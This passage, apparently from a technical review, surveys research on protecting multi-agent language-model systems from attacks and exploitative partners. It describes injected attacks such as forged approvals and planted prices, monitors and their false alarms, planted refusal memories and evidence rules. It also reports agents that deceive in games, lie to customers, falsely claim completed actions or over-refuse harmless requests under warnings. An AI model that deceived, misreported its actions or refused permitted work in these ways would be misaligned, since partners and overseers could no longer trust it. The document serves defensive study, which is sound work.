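*WeClawArena* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that work for different people and have to complete a task together. The tasks include bargaining, travel booking and software development, and each agent can see only its own user's files and records. Each of the 124 basic tasks has one version without an attacker and four with different attacks, such as a forged approval or a false price planted in a database. Software checks whether the agents completed the task, and a language model judges separately whether the attack caused harm. The table gives the results for four of the eight models.

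| Model | Tasks completed without an attacker | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that caused harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 61.3% | 46.6% | 3.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48.4% | 33.3% | 25.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.7% | 15.1% | 51.7% |
| Qwen3 235B | 29.0% | 25.0% | 55.6% |

Attacks harmed Qwen3 235B more often than any other model, yet its completion rate fell by only four points under attack, the smallest fall of any model. (Its results cover only 296 of the 496 attacked runs.) A drop in completed tasks is therefore a poor substitute for counting harm. In one bargaining run, the buyer adopted a false price that an attacker had planted and ordered at exactly that price, and the software recorded a completed purchase.

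The combined results also show that agents can avoid harm from an attack and still fail the task. Of the 3,743 attacked runs that the model judged, 2,591 ended without harm from the attack, but the agents completed the task in only 640 of those. Caution does not explain all of these failures, since the eight models completed only 37% of tasks even without an attacker.

That makes it hard to estimate H from this benchmark. When agents fail a task without an attacker, they may have wrongly refused an honest partner or just made a mistake with the software. The versions without an attacker also don't deliberately include honest partners that look suspicious, such as a supplier that has really changed its bank account. Wang and colleagues use these versions partly to check the judge, which wrongly reported a successful attack in 0.3% of them.

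Hagag and colleagues focus on comparing defences. They run each condition with and without an attack and report how much a defence changes the attack success rate and the share of ordinary tasks completed. In one coding test, an attacker had compromised one of the agents. A monitor, a separate model that approves or blocks each action, cut attack success from 72% to 12%. It also blocked at least one harmless action in 28% of ordinary tasks, but the agents tried again, and the share of tasks they completed did not change measurably. Making the monitor less sensitive eliminated these false alarms but raised attack success to 30%.

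Another defence, the dual-LLM pattern, uses an isolated model to summarise untrusted material before the main agent sees it. This lowered the completion rate on coding tasks by 9.2 percentage points because the summaries lost information. The drop occurs whether or not an attacker is present.

Completion rates may understate the harm of over-vigilance more in trade than in coding, because a coding agent can repeat a blocked action, while an honest supplier that the buyer refuses may not write again. Most of the tests by Hagag and colleagues involve agents that are supposed to share a goal, so they have no honest trading partner whose losses could be recorded. Their resource-allocation games come closer to measuring such losses, since they compare the rewards of colluding agents with those of the others. Hagag and colleagues say the defences probably look more effective than they would be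 against an adaptive opponent, because the attacks follow fixed templates.

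## Instructing an agent to be suspicious

The easiest defence is to add a sentence or two to the system prompt telling the agent to be careful. This requires no training, extra software or information about the partner, but it may do little except make the agent refuse more often.

An early experiment used the trust game, in which one player receives $10 and chooses how much to send to a second player, who receives three times that amount and can return any part of it. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?*, had language models play the first player in the roles of 53 invented people. They then repeated the game with an extra instruction, either "you need to trust the other player" or "you must not trust the other player". Only a few models, including GPT-4, followed both instructions. Most followed the instruction not to trust;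 text-davinci-003, for example, sent $1.26 less on average. Xie and colleagues concluded that an agent's trust is generally easier to undermine than to enhance.

These models are now obsolete. If newer ones respond the same way, a developer who has made an agent too suspicious can't count on a friendlier instruction to correct this. The first player decides before the second has done anything, so the experiment shows how instructions change an agent's overall readiness to trust (its bias), but not whether they help it tell honest partners from exploitative ones.

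### Warnings and planted memories

In *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) measured both what warnings prevent and their drawbacks. They simulated a research laboratory run by seven agents, including a project manager, a literature specialist and a robot technician, that worked on a research task by messaging one another. Early in each run, the researchers sent a harmful instruction to one agent chosen at random. They excluded the manager, because it had authority over the others, and the technician, because it would probably have obeyed without spreading the instruction. The attack succeeded if the laboratory's robot carried out the instruction.

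This is closer to a break-in than to exploitation by a trading partner. But like the buyer agent, the other agents received messages from someone they normally cooperated with and had to decide whether to act on them.

The researchers tried two warnings. In the passive warning, they told agents to look out for attempts to talk them out of their rules, analyse requests carefully and stick to their usual procedures. In the active warning, they also told agents to alert the other agents.

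They also tried planting false memories, which they call "vaccines". Each agent keeps a history of the messages it has received and what it did about them, and the model reads this history before it acts. The researchers put invented events at the start of the history. In one, a human urgently orders the agent to flood the laboratory to test a new drainage system, and the agent ignores the order because it reasons that flooding could damage the equipment and that the message may come from someone malicious. In passive memories like this one, the agent only refuses. In active memories, it also contacts a colleague. In one of these, the manager urgently asks the agent to send the microscopes to an outside address, and the agent warns a colleague about a possible security breach and asks the colleague to carry on working.

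Language models tend to continue patterns in the text they are given, so an agent whose memory shows it refusing a bad order is more likely to refuse the next one. None of the planted memories resembled the attack in the test.

Peigné and colleagues tested five OpenAI models from 2024 or earlier. For each model and defence, they ran 36 simulations, three for each of 12 versions of the harmful instruction. In a separate test of cooperation, they gave 30 agents from ordinary simulations six odd but harmless requests each, such as studying the long-term effects of low-level radiation on health. The table shows averages over the five models. The last column is an estimate of what a buyer agent with the same rates would earn per supplier on the valve order, in hundreds of dollars, if 20% of suppliers were exploitative.

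| Defence | Runs in which the attack failed | Harmless requests accepted | Buyer's estimated earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% | 5.1 |
| Passive warning | 87.2% | 52.3% | 3.2 |
| Active warning | 87.8% | 60.7% | 3.9 |
| Passive planted memory | 83.3% | 87.5% | 5.7 |
| Active planted memory | 90.0% | 87.6% | 6.2 |

Both warnings cut successful attacks by nearly half, but they also made the agents refuse many more harmless requests. The planted memories gave similar protection with no measurable loss of cooperation. Each average in the first column comes from 180 runs, so a three-point gap between two defences could easily be chance. The 35-point fall in accepted requests under the passive warning is too large to be chance.

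The earnings are rough estimates because they combine rates from two experiments, and because most honest suppliers send ordinary messages rather than odd ones. Taken at face value, they imply that the passive warning would raise earnings only if more than about 45% of suppliers were exploitative, while the active planted memory would do better than no defence whatever the share of exploitative suppliers.

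The effects varied widely between models. With the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, both warnings stopped every attack, but the share of harmless requests it accepted fell from 91.7% to 26.1% with the passive warning and 16.7% with the active one. The passive planted memory also stopped every attack, and the model still accepted 91.7% of harmless requests. Both warnings made GPT-3.5 Turbo less safe. The share of attacks that failed fell from 86.1% to 72.2% with the passive warning and 66.7% with the active one. With GPT-4o mini, half the attacks failed with or without the passive memory, but 86.1% failed with the active memory.

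Peigné and colleagues didn't test why examples reduced cooperation less than rules did. One possible reason is that the warnings didn't show agents what a bad request looks like. They told agents to be alert and, in the passive version, to follow their usual procedures. An odd request departs from those procedures even when it is harmless. The planted memories show an obviously destructive order, such as one to flood the laboratory, and the reasons for refusing it. A harmless request to study radiation has little in common with that order, so agents may be less likely to refuse it.

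Alternatively, a single past event may influence a model less than a standing instruction does. But then planted memories should also protect less than warnings, and with the August version of GPT-4o the passive memory protected just as well.

Planted memories may have drawbacks that this experiment didn't measure. In the microscope example, the agent remembers its manager sending a malicious message, which could make it doubt the manager's real orders. A buyer agent that consults a partner record would have a similar problem if the developer planted a memory of fraud by a real supplier. The developer could use an invented company and label the event as an example, but a labelled example may not work as well as one presented as the agent's own memory.

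The experiment covers only one laboratory and one type of attack, and Peigné and colleagues describe both their attacks and their defences as simple. Accepting odd requests is only a proxy for cooperation. An agent could accept every request and still work badly with others, so the researchers suggest measuring what the whole system achieves instead.

### Suspicion in debates and games with newer models

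A warning can help an agent resist false information with little loss of accuracy on true information, provided the agent has something else to rely on. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (Becker, Wahle and colleagues, 2026), three agents debated questions after some of them had read a false passage. None of the agents intended to deceive the others. When an agent worked alone, a relevant false passage reduced its accuracy by 12 to 43 percentage points. A one-sentence warning that the information might be unreliable recovered up to 18 points when the agents voted on the answer, and up to 28 when they had to reach a consensus. When the passage was true, the warning did not significantly reduce accuracy under voting.

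An agent that doubts a passage can still answer from its own knowledge, and it can listen to colleagues who haven't read the passage. A buyer agent that doubts a supplier's claim about its stock has no knowledge of its own to use instead, so it refuses or asks for more evidence. Doubt therefore has a greater downside for the buyer agent.

Suspicious customers also catch more lies. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), a simulated customer starts with low, medium or high trust in a support agent that may lie to it. Customers with higher initial trust were less likely to detect a lie. Initial trust had little effect on how often the support agents lied, which was around 24–25% of the time without an instruction to deceive, averaged over 18 models. The detection rate covers only rounds in which the agent lied, so it doesn't show how often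 distrustful customers rejected the truth.

Specific alerts can also make agents more resistant. In the price negotiations in *Thinking Out Loud* (2026), a monitor compared the seller's private reasoning with its messages and alerted the buyer to deception, which led to fewer deals, more walk-aways and lower prices. A real buyer agent can't read a supplier's private reasoning, so it would need a different source of alerts.

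Doubting an honest partner can be dangerous. *Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026) describes a game with four agents and four rooms, three of which contained food. An agent alone in a food room earned two points, two agents sharing one earned a point each, and three or more earned nothing. Any agent that entered the fourth room lost a point, and only one agent knew which room that was. Across eight recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the informed agent deceived the others in 73% of runs, counting silence as deception.

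In the 79 runs where the informed agent was honest, agents that openly questioned its warning entered the bad room about twice as often as those that didn't. Nobody had told them to be sceptical, and the questioning may not have caused the bad choices, since some models may be both more argumentative and worse at the game. But the questioning agents could have avoided the named room without trusting the warning. If we ignore the food, a player should avoid that room unless she thinks the warning makes it less likely than the others to be the bad one. An agent can often protect itself from a possible lie without acting as though the claim were false.

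Casey and colleagues also tried telling all four agents that one of them knew which room was bad, without saying which one. This nearly eliminated deception in six of the eight models. The change gave the agents a fact about their situation instead of an instruction to be suspicious, and it affected the potential deceiver as well as the others. A company might get a similar effect by announcing that its buyer agent confirms certificates with the laboratory, although a supplier's reasons for lying differ from those of a player in this game.

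### Changing an answer only on evidence

An instruction can tell an agent what should count as a reason, instead of telling it to be suspicious in general. *Correction or Manipulation?* includes a careful test of such an instruction, but with users who disagree with the agent rather than partner agents that trade with it. Unlike a trading partner, a user doesn't respond to a refusal by going to trade with someone else, but in both settings the agent has to decide when somebody else's claim is a good enough reason to change its mind.

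The researchers asked seven models questions from law, medicine, science and other fields, and kept only those that a model answered the same way every time. A simulated user then disagreed with the model and pressed it to switch to a wrong answer if it had been right, or to the right answer if it had been wrong. The user's wording was the same in both cases and included no argument. The user might simply disagree, claim to be an expert, repeat the demand or cite a textbook. The textbook was real when the user was right and invented when the user was wrong, and the model couldn't open it in either case.

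The two GPT-6 Luna models gave in to wrong users at most 25% of the time and had a d′ between 1.5 and 1.8. The three Ministral models and DeepSeek-V3.2 gave in much more readily and had a d′ below 0.9 under every type of pressure. Llama 3.3 70B gave in at least 96% of the time, whether or not the user was right.

Compared with plain disagreement, citations made five of the seven models more likely to give in, and they made DeepSeek-V3.2 and all three Ministral models worse at distinguishing right users from wrong ones. DeepSeek-V3.2 abandoned 55% of its correct answers when the user simply disagreed and 97% when the user cited a nonexistent textbook. More forceful wording made little difference for most models, and the GPT-6 models gave in less often to stronger statements. In almost every case, a model was most likely to give in the first time the user pressed it. An instruction to watch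 out for pushy partners would therefore miss the most effective type of pressure, a claim that looks like evidence but that the agent can't check.

The researchers then gave three of the models two alternative instructions. One was a short warning, "Be careful not to simply agree with the user." The other was a longer evidence rule, which told the model to recheck its answer when challenged and to change it only if the recheck or a specific argument from the user showed the answer was wrong. If the user gave no reason, the model had to ask for one. The table shows the results when the user claimed to be an expert.

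| Model | Instruction | Gave in to wrong users | Gave in to right users | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | None | 7% | 61% | 1.75 | +0.60 |
| | Short warning | 4% | 49% | 1.68 | +0.88 |
| | Evidence rule | 1% | 32% | 1.86 | +1.40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | None | 97% | 99% | 0.23 | −2.00 |
| | Short warning | 79% | 97% | 0.98 | −1.28 |
| | Evidence rule | 11% | 38% | 0.93 | +0.77 |
| Ministral 3 3B | None | 62% | 88% | 0.84 | −0.72 |
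| | Short warning | 65% | 85% | 0.62 | −0.70 |
| | Evidence rule | 78% | 87% | 0.33 | −0.93 |

The evidence rule made GPT-6 Luna much more reluctant to change its answer, but its d′ hardly changed. If right and wrong users are equally common, then for every 100 of each, the rule prevents 6 wrongful concessions and makes the model reject 29 more valid corrections. It is worth using only if a wrongful concession is at least nearly five times as bad as rejecting a valid correction. In the valve example, the loss is four times the gain, so the rule would not quite be worth using.

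The same rule helps Llama more, preventing 87 wrongful concessions but losing 61 valid corrections. Llama gives in to nearly everybody without the rule, so it has a lot to gain from becoming stricter. Its d′ also rose, but the starting value is unreliable because the rates were so close to 100%, and the short warning raised d′ by as much as the evidence rule did.

When users cited sources, the evidence rule improved Llama's discrimination compared with both no instruction and the short warning. This was the study's only reliable improvement over both. Llama still gave in to 70% of the users who cited invented textbooks, compared with 97% of those who cited real ones. It may have recognised some of the real titles, which a buyer agent couldn't do with an unfamiliar supplier's paperwork.

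Ministral 3 3B gave in to wrong experts more often under the evidence rule than without it. Its d′ also fell, but not significantly after correction for multiple tests. A small model may not be able to follow a rule with this many conditions.

The rule gives the model little new information, because the model rechecks its answer with the same knowledge that produced it. The researchers chose questions on which the model kept making the same mistake. When a user only asked models to double-check, they corrected their wrong answers between 3% and 40% of the time. The system prompts that Gupta and Tanwisuth tested likewise had less effect on d′ than on how often models refused.

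The evidence rule may do less harm than the test suggests, because the models asked a clarifying question in 16.9% of all conversations but the simulated users followed a script and never answered. An honest supplier could reply with a certificate number, and the agent might then accept a claim it had been right to doubt without evidence.

### Tying a rule to something the partner can't fake

The same models behaved very differently when they had a rule specifying exactly what to look for. In the second part of *Correction or Manipulation?*, the agent worked in customer support and could change an account's email address. Its instructions allowed this only if the system reported that the user had entered a valid verification code. Otherwise, the agent had to refuse and offer to send a new code or pass the request to a human. The users pressured the agent by claiming authority, citing sources,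 repeating themselves or saying that others agreed with them.

Five of the seven models never made the change without valid verification, in 960 conversations each. They included Llama and DeepSeek, which had readily abandoned correct answers in the first part. The five also carried out at least 98% of verified users' requests, so they weren't simply refusing everybody.

The two smallest models did worse. Ministral 3 3B sometimes changed the address without verification, mostly when the user claimed authority. That claim worked in 36% of the conversations where users made it. Ministral 3 8B rarely made unverified changes, but it refused about half of the verified users, and in 20% of the conversations with verified users it said it had changed the address when it hadn't. A company that counted only unauthorised changes would have missed both of the 8B model's failures.

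The rule probably worked because it left the agent little to judge. Only the system's report mattered, and the user couldn't alter it, so the agent didn't have to decide whether the user sounded like an expert. In the first part, the model had to judge the claim itself and had nothing reliable to judge it by. But the two parts differ in other ways, and the second used a single type of scenario in which the system's report was never wrong. The researchers also didn't try the evidence rule in the second part, so they can't say whether adding it would have helped the smaller models.

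### Writing the instruction

A good instruction for the buyer agent should name a trigger that the agent can observe and that is more common among exploitative suppliers than honest ones. "Be suspicious of new suppliers" has no such trigger. Neither does "watch out for pressure", because honest suppliers also have deadlines and a skilled fraudster can be patient. Squire's guarded buyer had a more specific trigger, but it couldn't check the phone numbers it accepted, so a fraudster only had to invent one. A developer can look for triggers in deals the agent has already lost.

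The instruction should also say what to do when the agent is unsure. An agent that can only pay or refuse will turn doubt into refusal. The customer-support agent had two other options, sending a new code and passing the request to a human. The buyer agent can ask for a certificate, order a smaller quantity first, or refer the deal to a person. Its instruction might read:

> Before paying a new supplier more than $500 in advance, ask for its test certificate number and check it with the laboratory that issued the certificate. If the laboratory confirms the certificate, pay. If it has no record, tell the supplier and ask once for a corrected number. If the laboratory has no record of that number either, order from our usual supplier and send the correspondence to the purchasing manager. Do not count urgency, job titles, clumsy writing or documents you cannot confirm as evidence for or against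 a supplier.

The $500 limit follows from the payoffs used earlier, under which even a perfect $100 check costs more than it is worth on a smaller payment. Below the limit, the company can apply the 20% trust threshold.

Asking once for a corrected number protects honest suppliers that make mistakes, and it gives an exploitative supplier only one more chance to guess. The last sentence of the instruction stops the agent from rejecting awkward but honest suppliers or trusting polished but dishonest ones.

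A developer who borrows the evidence rule from *Correction or Manipulation?* should remove the part that tells the model to accept facts only the user could know about her own situation. That exemption makes sense for a user the agent serves, but it would let a supplier lie about things the buyer can't see, such as how many valves are in its warehouse.

Finally, the developer can add examples, including some in which the agent accepts a request. Peigné and colleagues used only examples of refusal and found no average loss of cooperation, but their models accepted most odd requests to begin with. Examples of refusal alone could do more harm to models that, like those in *Multimodal-SEA*, already refuse many legitimate requests. This is a guess, since Peigné and colleagues didn't test a mixed set.

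The examples should separate the evidence from the impression a supplier makes. In one, a supplier writes in broken English, is in a hurry and gives a certificate number with a digit missing. The agent asks about it, the supplier corrects the number, the laboratory confirms it and the agent pays. In the other, a supplier writes fluently, attaches an impressive certificate and offers to accept half the money on delivery. The laboratory has no record of the certificate or of the corrected number the supplier sends, so the agent orders from its usual supplier. If the accepted supplier were also the more polished one, the model might learn to reward good writing.

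The developer then has to test the wording on the model that will use it, with both honest and exploitative suppliers, and repeat the test whenever the model changes. The passive warning that stopped every attack on one version of GPT-4o let more attacks through on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

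## Modelling the partner's type and motives

An instruction tells the buyer agent what to look for in a supplier's messages and documents. An agent that deals with the same supplier more than once can also learn from how the orders turn out. Opponent modelling means estimating what kind of partner one faces and choosing a reply that suits it. Despite the name, it covers honest partners too. It has five steps:

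1. List the types of partner the agent might meet and how common each type is.
2. Work out what each type would probably do next.
3. Compare these predictions with what the partner does.
4. Raise the probability of the types that predicted it well and lower the others.
5. Choose the action that earns the most given the new probabilities.

### Updating on a supplier's deliveries

Suppose that an honest supplier delivers 95% of its orders properly, while an exploiter delivers 70%, which is enough to keep some customers. One supplier in ten is an exploiter. If s is the agent's suspicion, meaning the probability that this supplier is an exploiter, then Bayes' rule gives the new suspicion after a good delivery as

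0.70s / [0.70s + 0.95(1 − s)]

After a failed delivery, the agent uses 0.30 and 0.05 instead. The last column is based on the limits calculated earlier for the imperfect check, which is worth buying when the chance of exploitation is between about 6% and 47%.

| Latest event | Suspicion | Best reply on the next order |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 10% | Check |
| Good delivery | 7.6% | Check |
| Good delivery | 5.7% | Pay |
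| Failed delivery | 27% | Check |
| Failed delivery | 68% | Refuse |

A failure is six times as likely from an exploiter as from an honest supplier, whereas a good delivery is only slightly more likely from an honest one. It therefore takes six good deliveries to cancel one failure. If we ignore the results of its checks, the agent tolerates one failure but refuses a supplier that fails twice in its first six orders. This rule excludes 58% of exploiters and 3% of honest suppliers, but the agent catches each exploiter only after two failures.

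The limits in the table assume that an exploiter is certain to cheat on the order in question. If it instead delivers 70% of the time, an order with it loses 5 on average (0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 40), while an order with an honest supplier earns 7.5. Without a check, the agent should then keep paying until its suspicion reaches 60%. The stricter limits make sense if the next order might be the one the exploiter is waiting to cheat on.

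### The exploiter that waits

The two types in this example never change their behaviour. Suppose instead that a supplier delivers ten small orders perfectly, then asks for advance payment on an order ten times the usual size and doesn't deliver it. The agent's suspicion has fallen to 0.5%, so it pays without checking and loses ten times what it would have lost on a usual order. The supplier's first ten deliveries were perfect, while about 40% of honest suppliers would have failed at least once in ten orders.

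The developer can add a third type, a patient exploiter that always delivers small orders and always cheats on large ones. If 2% of suppliers are like this, ten perfect deliveries raise the probability of this type to 3.6%, because a patient exploiter is slightly more likely than an honest supplier to deliver perfectly ten times. On an order ten times the usual size, a $100 check is worth buying whenever the chance of exploitation is above 3.3%, so the agent checks.

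This works only if the developer thinks of the patient exploiter in advance. Other exploiters might cheat only in December, or only on parts that are hard to test, and no list will contain them all.

### Language models that guess a partner's strategy

A language model can write its own list of strategies that a partner might be using. Cross, Xiang and colleagues (2024) built an agent, described in *Hypothetical Minds*, in which GPT-4 reads the history of a game and proposes hypotheses about the other player's strategy, such as that it always defects. GPT-4 then predicts the player's next move under each of the best hypotheses. Each hypothesis has a value, which moves 30% of the way towards 1 after a correct prediction and 30% of the way towards −1 after a wrong one. When the value reaches 0.7, the agent plans as if the hypothesis were true.

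A hypothesis that starts at 0 needs four correct predictions in a row to reach 0.7. One wrong prediction lowers even a hypothesis at the maximum value to 0.4, and the agent then falls back on its latest guess. A partner therefore can't build up trust indefinitely, whereas it can with the buyer's running probability.

Cross and colleagues tested the agent in four simulated environments. One was a prisoner's dilemma in which players walk around a map collecting resources that stand for cooperation or defection. The table shows average rewards over five episodes with four of the ten kinds of partner. OPRE is an agent trained by trial and error over a very large number of steps.

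| Partner | Hypothetical Minds | Best other language-model agent | OPRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 78.7 | 87.2 | 102.5 |
| Plays Tit for Tat | 52.5 | 42.2 | 37.4 |
| Defects, then plays Tit for Tat | 42.1 | 36.8 | 38.7 |
| Cooperates, then defects | 20.9 | 28.4 | 38.3 |

Hypothetical Minds did best with partners that reciprocate. It forgave some defections by Tit for Tat, which prevented repeated retaliation, and when a partner started by defecting, it punished that partner until it cooperated. But it scored lower than every other language-model agent against the partner that cooperates and then defects, which behaves much like the patient exploiter. Clumsy movement around the map may explain why it lost to OPRE, but can't easily explain why it scored below the other language-model agents, which used the same component for choosing where to go.

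The experiment included honest partners, but the scores count only the agent's own reward, so a high score in the first row may come from exploiting a partner that always cooperates. A buyer agent that models its partners has the same incentive if it discovers a supplier that ships whether or not it gets paid. Its developer has to decide whether the agent's payoff should include the supplier's interests, or at least the future orders the agent would lose.

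*Suspicion-Agent* (Guo, Yang et al., 2023) used GPT-4 to model opponents in Leduc Hold'em, a simplified form of poker. After each game, the agent saw the opponent's cards and described how that opponent tended to play. In the next game, it used this description to guess the opponent's hand and estimate how the opponent would respond to each possible move. A deeper version also considered what the opponent would infer from the agent's moves.

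The deeper version beat three of four trained poker programs over 100 games each, winning between 24 and 142 chips. It lost 22 chips to CFR+, a program designed to play close to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Against a program that often bluffed, the agent lost 72 chips with no model of the opponent and 26 when it only guessed the opponent's cards. With the deeper version, it won 24. Guessing the cards made it fold more often, which opponents could exploit by bluffing. One hundred games is a small sample, so luck may account for part of these differences. No honest partners took part, because in poker one player's gain is always the other's loss.

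*Avalon's Game of Thoughts* (2023) moved to a game that includes allies. In the board game Avalon, good and evil players have hidden roles, so the good players need to cooperate without knowing for certain who is on their side. The paper presents a prompting method called recursive contemplation and illustrates it with games in which the agent recognises deception and works out the intentions behind it. These examples involve honest teammates, but they don't measure how often the agent wrongly suspects one.

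### Rating the advice to judge the adviser

These systems ran on models that are now obsolete. In 2026, Robinson and colleagues built a newer version of the idea for their experiments with helpful and malicious advisers. Their agents could usually tell that malicious suggestions were bad but often followed them anyway, so the researchers separated the judgement from the adviser's persuasion in what they call a vigilance harness.

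The harness queries the model three times, in separate contexts. In the first, the model reads the adviser's message and extracts the recommended action. In the second, it rates that action from −1 to 1 without seeing the message, and in the third, it chooses an action as though there had been no advice. The harness uses the rating to update λ, its estimate, between 0 and 1, of how useful the adviser is. If the recommended action differs from the model's own choice, the agent takes the advice only when λ is higher than τ, the model's success rate when it works alone.

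Robinson and colleagues give a rating v the likelihood (1 + v)/2 if the adviser is benevolent, and use Bayes' rule to update λ, the estimated probability that the adviser is benevolent. To keep λ from jumping, they move it only |v|/2 of the way to the new value. If λ starts at 0.5, a positive first rating v raises it to 0.5 + 0.25v².

A new adviser has difficulty influencing the agent. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time alone will follow an adviser's first suggestion only if it rates the suggestion above about 0.9, but the average rating of honest advice was 0.54. In two of the three tasks, choosing a listing and choosing a code change, the agent makes only one decision, so the adviser has no second chance.

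The results fit this. The table gives approximate success rates averaged over six models and three tasks, calculated from the changes that Robinson and colleagues report. The warning is a short instruction that the recommendation may be helpful or manipulative and that the agent should follow it only if it believes the recommendation is correct.

| | Malicious adviser | Honest adviser |
|---|---|---|
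| No defence | 31% | 91% |
| Warning | 49% | 76% |
| Vigilance harness | 67% | 74% |

Without an adviser, the agents succeeded about 71% of the time, and honest advice added 20 percentage points. Robinson and colleagues say the harness largely retains the benefit of honest advice, but on these averages it keeps about 3 of those 20 points. An agent that ignored all advice would do about as well. They explain that their models were already good at the tasks, so they had more to lose from bad advice than to gain from good advice.

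The harness still does better than the warning when advisers are malicious, and almost as well as the warning when they are honest. The harness is better than no defence if more than about 32% of advisers are malicious, while the warning is better than no defence only above 46%.

A patient exploiter can also defeat the harness. Suppose an adviser makes five suggestions in a row that the agent rates at 0.54, which raises λ from 0.5 to 0.79. If the agent rates the sixth suggestion at −0.47, the average for malicious advice, λ falls only to 0.74. An agent with a τ of 0.7 would follow the sixth suggestion despite having just rated it as harmful. A developer could prevent this by adding a rule that the agent never takes an action it rates below zero.

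The method works only if the agent can rate the action. The buyer agent can compare two listings, but it can't tell whether paying a supplier is a good idea when that depends on what is in the supplier's warehouse.

### Discounting speakers who have something to gain

When an agent can't judge a claim directly, it can still consider why the speaker is making it. *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models do this.

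In the first experiment, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet estimated the difference between the numbers of blue and yellow dots in noisy images. They then saw another player's estimate, which they had either received as deliberate advice or "spied" on. Both models moved further towards spied estimates than towards advice, as people do, and they gave advice more weight when the players were rewarded together than when they competed.

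The second experiment varied the speaker's motives more finely. A stranger, neighbour, friend or lover recommended a financial product, property or medical treatment, and stood to gain $0, $10, $100 or $1,000 for doing so. The models rated how trustworthy each speaker was, how attractive each incentive was and how good the recommended option was. Wu and colleagues compared the last rating with the predictions of a mathematical model, in which a speaker chooses what to say by maximising

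λ × (listener's reward) + (1 − λ) × (speaker's reward)

Here λ stands for the speaker's benevolence. A speaker with a λ of 1 recommends whatever is best for the listener, while one with a λ of 0 recommends whatever pays the speaker. In the second case, the listener learns little from a recommendation that earns a large commission. A rational listener infers from the recommendation how good the option probably is.

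GPT-4o's ratings correlated at 0.91 with these predictions, and those of the three other large models without built-in reasoning correlated at 0.79 to 0.88. Reasoning models did worse, with correlations of about 0.7 for o1 and o3-mini and 0.33 for DeepSeek-R1. The three small models had correlations between 0.29 and 0.61.

These correlations almost disappeared with real advertising. Wu and colleagues took transcripts of 300 sponsored segments from YouTube videos, removed the product names and asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B for the same three ratings. Across twelve combinations of model and prompt, no correlation was above 0.2, and most were below 0.1.

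Wu and colleagues suggest that the models overlook the speaker's motives because a natural advertisement contains so much other information. The short stories contained almost nothing besides the relationship and the payment. Two further results support this explanation. Adding a sentence that told the models to consider the channel's intentions and incentives significantly raised the correlation in eight of the twelve combinations, although the highest correlation was still only 0.31. Even with that sentence, the predictions generally fitted the shortest quarter of the transcripts better than the longest quarter.

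Another possible reason is that every YouTube channel was being paid, so the incentives varied less than in the stories and there was less variation for the ratings to reflect. The models' ratings may also have depended on how much the speaker knew about the product, which the mathematical model leaves out.

Wu and colleagues included benevolent speakers but didn't test cooperation with them. They measured whether a model's opinion of a product was consistent with its own opinion of the speaker, so a model that misjudged every speaker could still get a high score.

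More recent models can react strongly to an obvious motive. *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (2026) tested models in twelve audit settings where somebody pushed them to change an estimate. When the message also contained an inducement, such as a hint about employment from a chief financial officer, the models moved less towards the speaker's estimate than when it contained neutral filler of the same length, and they referred the matter to someone else 41 percentage points more often. These results measure resistance to pressure, and don't show whether the models would still accept a correct estimate from somebody who stood to gain from it.

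Honest suppliers profit from sales too, so the buyer agent can't distrust every speaker with a motive. Motives are more useful for choosing between sources. If a laboratory gets the same fee whatever its test shows, the agent should give the laboratory's report more weight than the supplier's claims.

### Responding to partners without finding the best reply

Even an agent with an accurate model of its partner may choose the wrong response. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in a collective-risk dilemma. Six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 to a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool has less than 120 units (20 per player) at the end, a catastrophe destroys everyone's savings with a known probability. The group does best by contributing nothing if the risk is below 50%, and by meeting the target exactly if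 it is above 50%.

When six copies of a model played together, four of the five models contributed about 20 units each at every risk level above zero. Three of these four did so even though, when asked separately, they correctly identified which strategy earned more at a given risk.

In 1,000 further games, one model played with five scripted partners that always contributed 0, always contributed 2, always contributed 4 or copied the group. Among the three fixed-contribution types, the partner's type explained 69% to 92% of the variation in four models' contributions, while risk explained at most 5%. The title's "without adaptation" is therefore too strong, because the models did adapt to their partners, though crudely. They played the best reply throughout in only 186 games, and in all of those the best reply was the equal share they tended to contribute anyway.

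A player that doesn't know its partners are scripted may reasonably contribute at first to find out how they behave. Huynh and colleagues therefore also counted contributions made after the pool had reached the target or could no longer reach it. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.6 Luna contributed almost nothing after that point. Qwen3-235B contributed an average of 12.1 units with partners that never contributed, and Grok 4.20 contributed 16.2 with partners that always gave the maximum. The game didn't display the total in the pool, so arithmetic mistakes may explain some of this waste.

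The partners that always contributed 2 test whether a model cooperates with honest partners. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite reached the target with them every time. Qwen3-235B contributed its share for nine rounds and nothing in the tenth, so the group missed the target by that one contribution in almost every game. Groups of five copies of Gemini and one of Qwen reached the target in only 11 of 30 games. Any model of Qwen based on its first nine rounds would have predicted another contribution in the tenth, although Qwen may not have intended to cheat anyone.

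Robinson and colleagues also found models that judged correctly but didn't act on their judgment, which suggests separating judging from acting. For the buyer agent, the language model could read the correspondence and record whether each delivery was good, while ordinary code updates the suspicion and applies the limits for paying, checking and refusing. Letting the model decide based on the suspicion is less safe, because giving models exact probabilities fixes some of their errors and creates others. The code should also account for order size, so that a long run of small deliveries doesn't let a supplier skip the check on a large one.

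## Checking claims before acting on them

Even a good model of a new supplier gives the buyer agent only a probability, such as a 20% chance that the supplier will take the money and ship nothing. The agent can often do better by checking what the supplier says. It first has to work out which claims it can check, and then which checks are worth doing.

### Sorting the claims

| Who can check the claim | Examples | What the agent should do |
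|---|---|---|
| The agent itself | The invoice adds up; the stated pressure rating is high enough for the pumps | Check every time, since this costs almost nothing |
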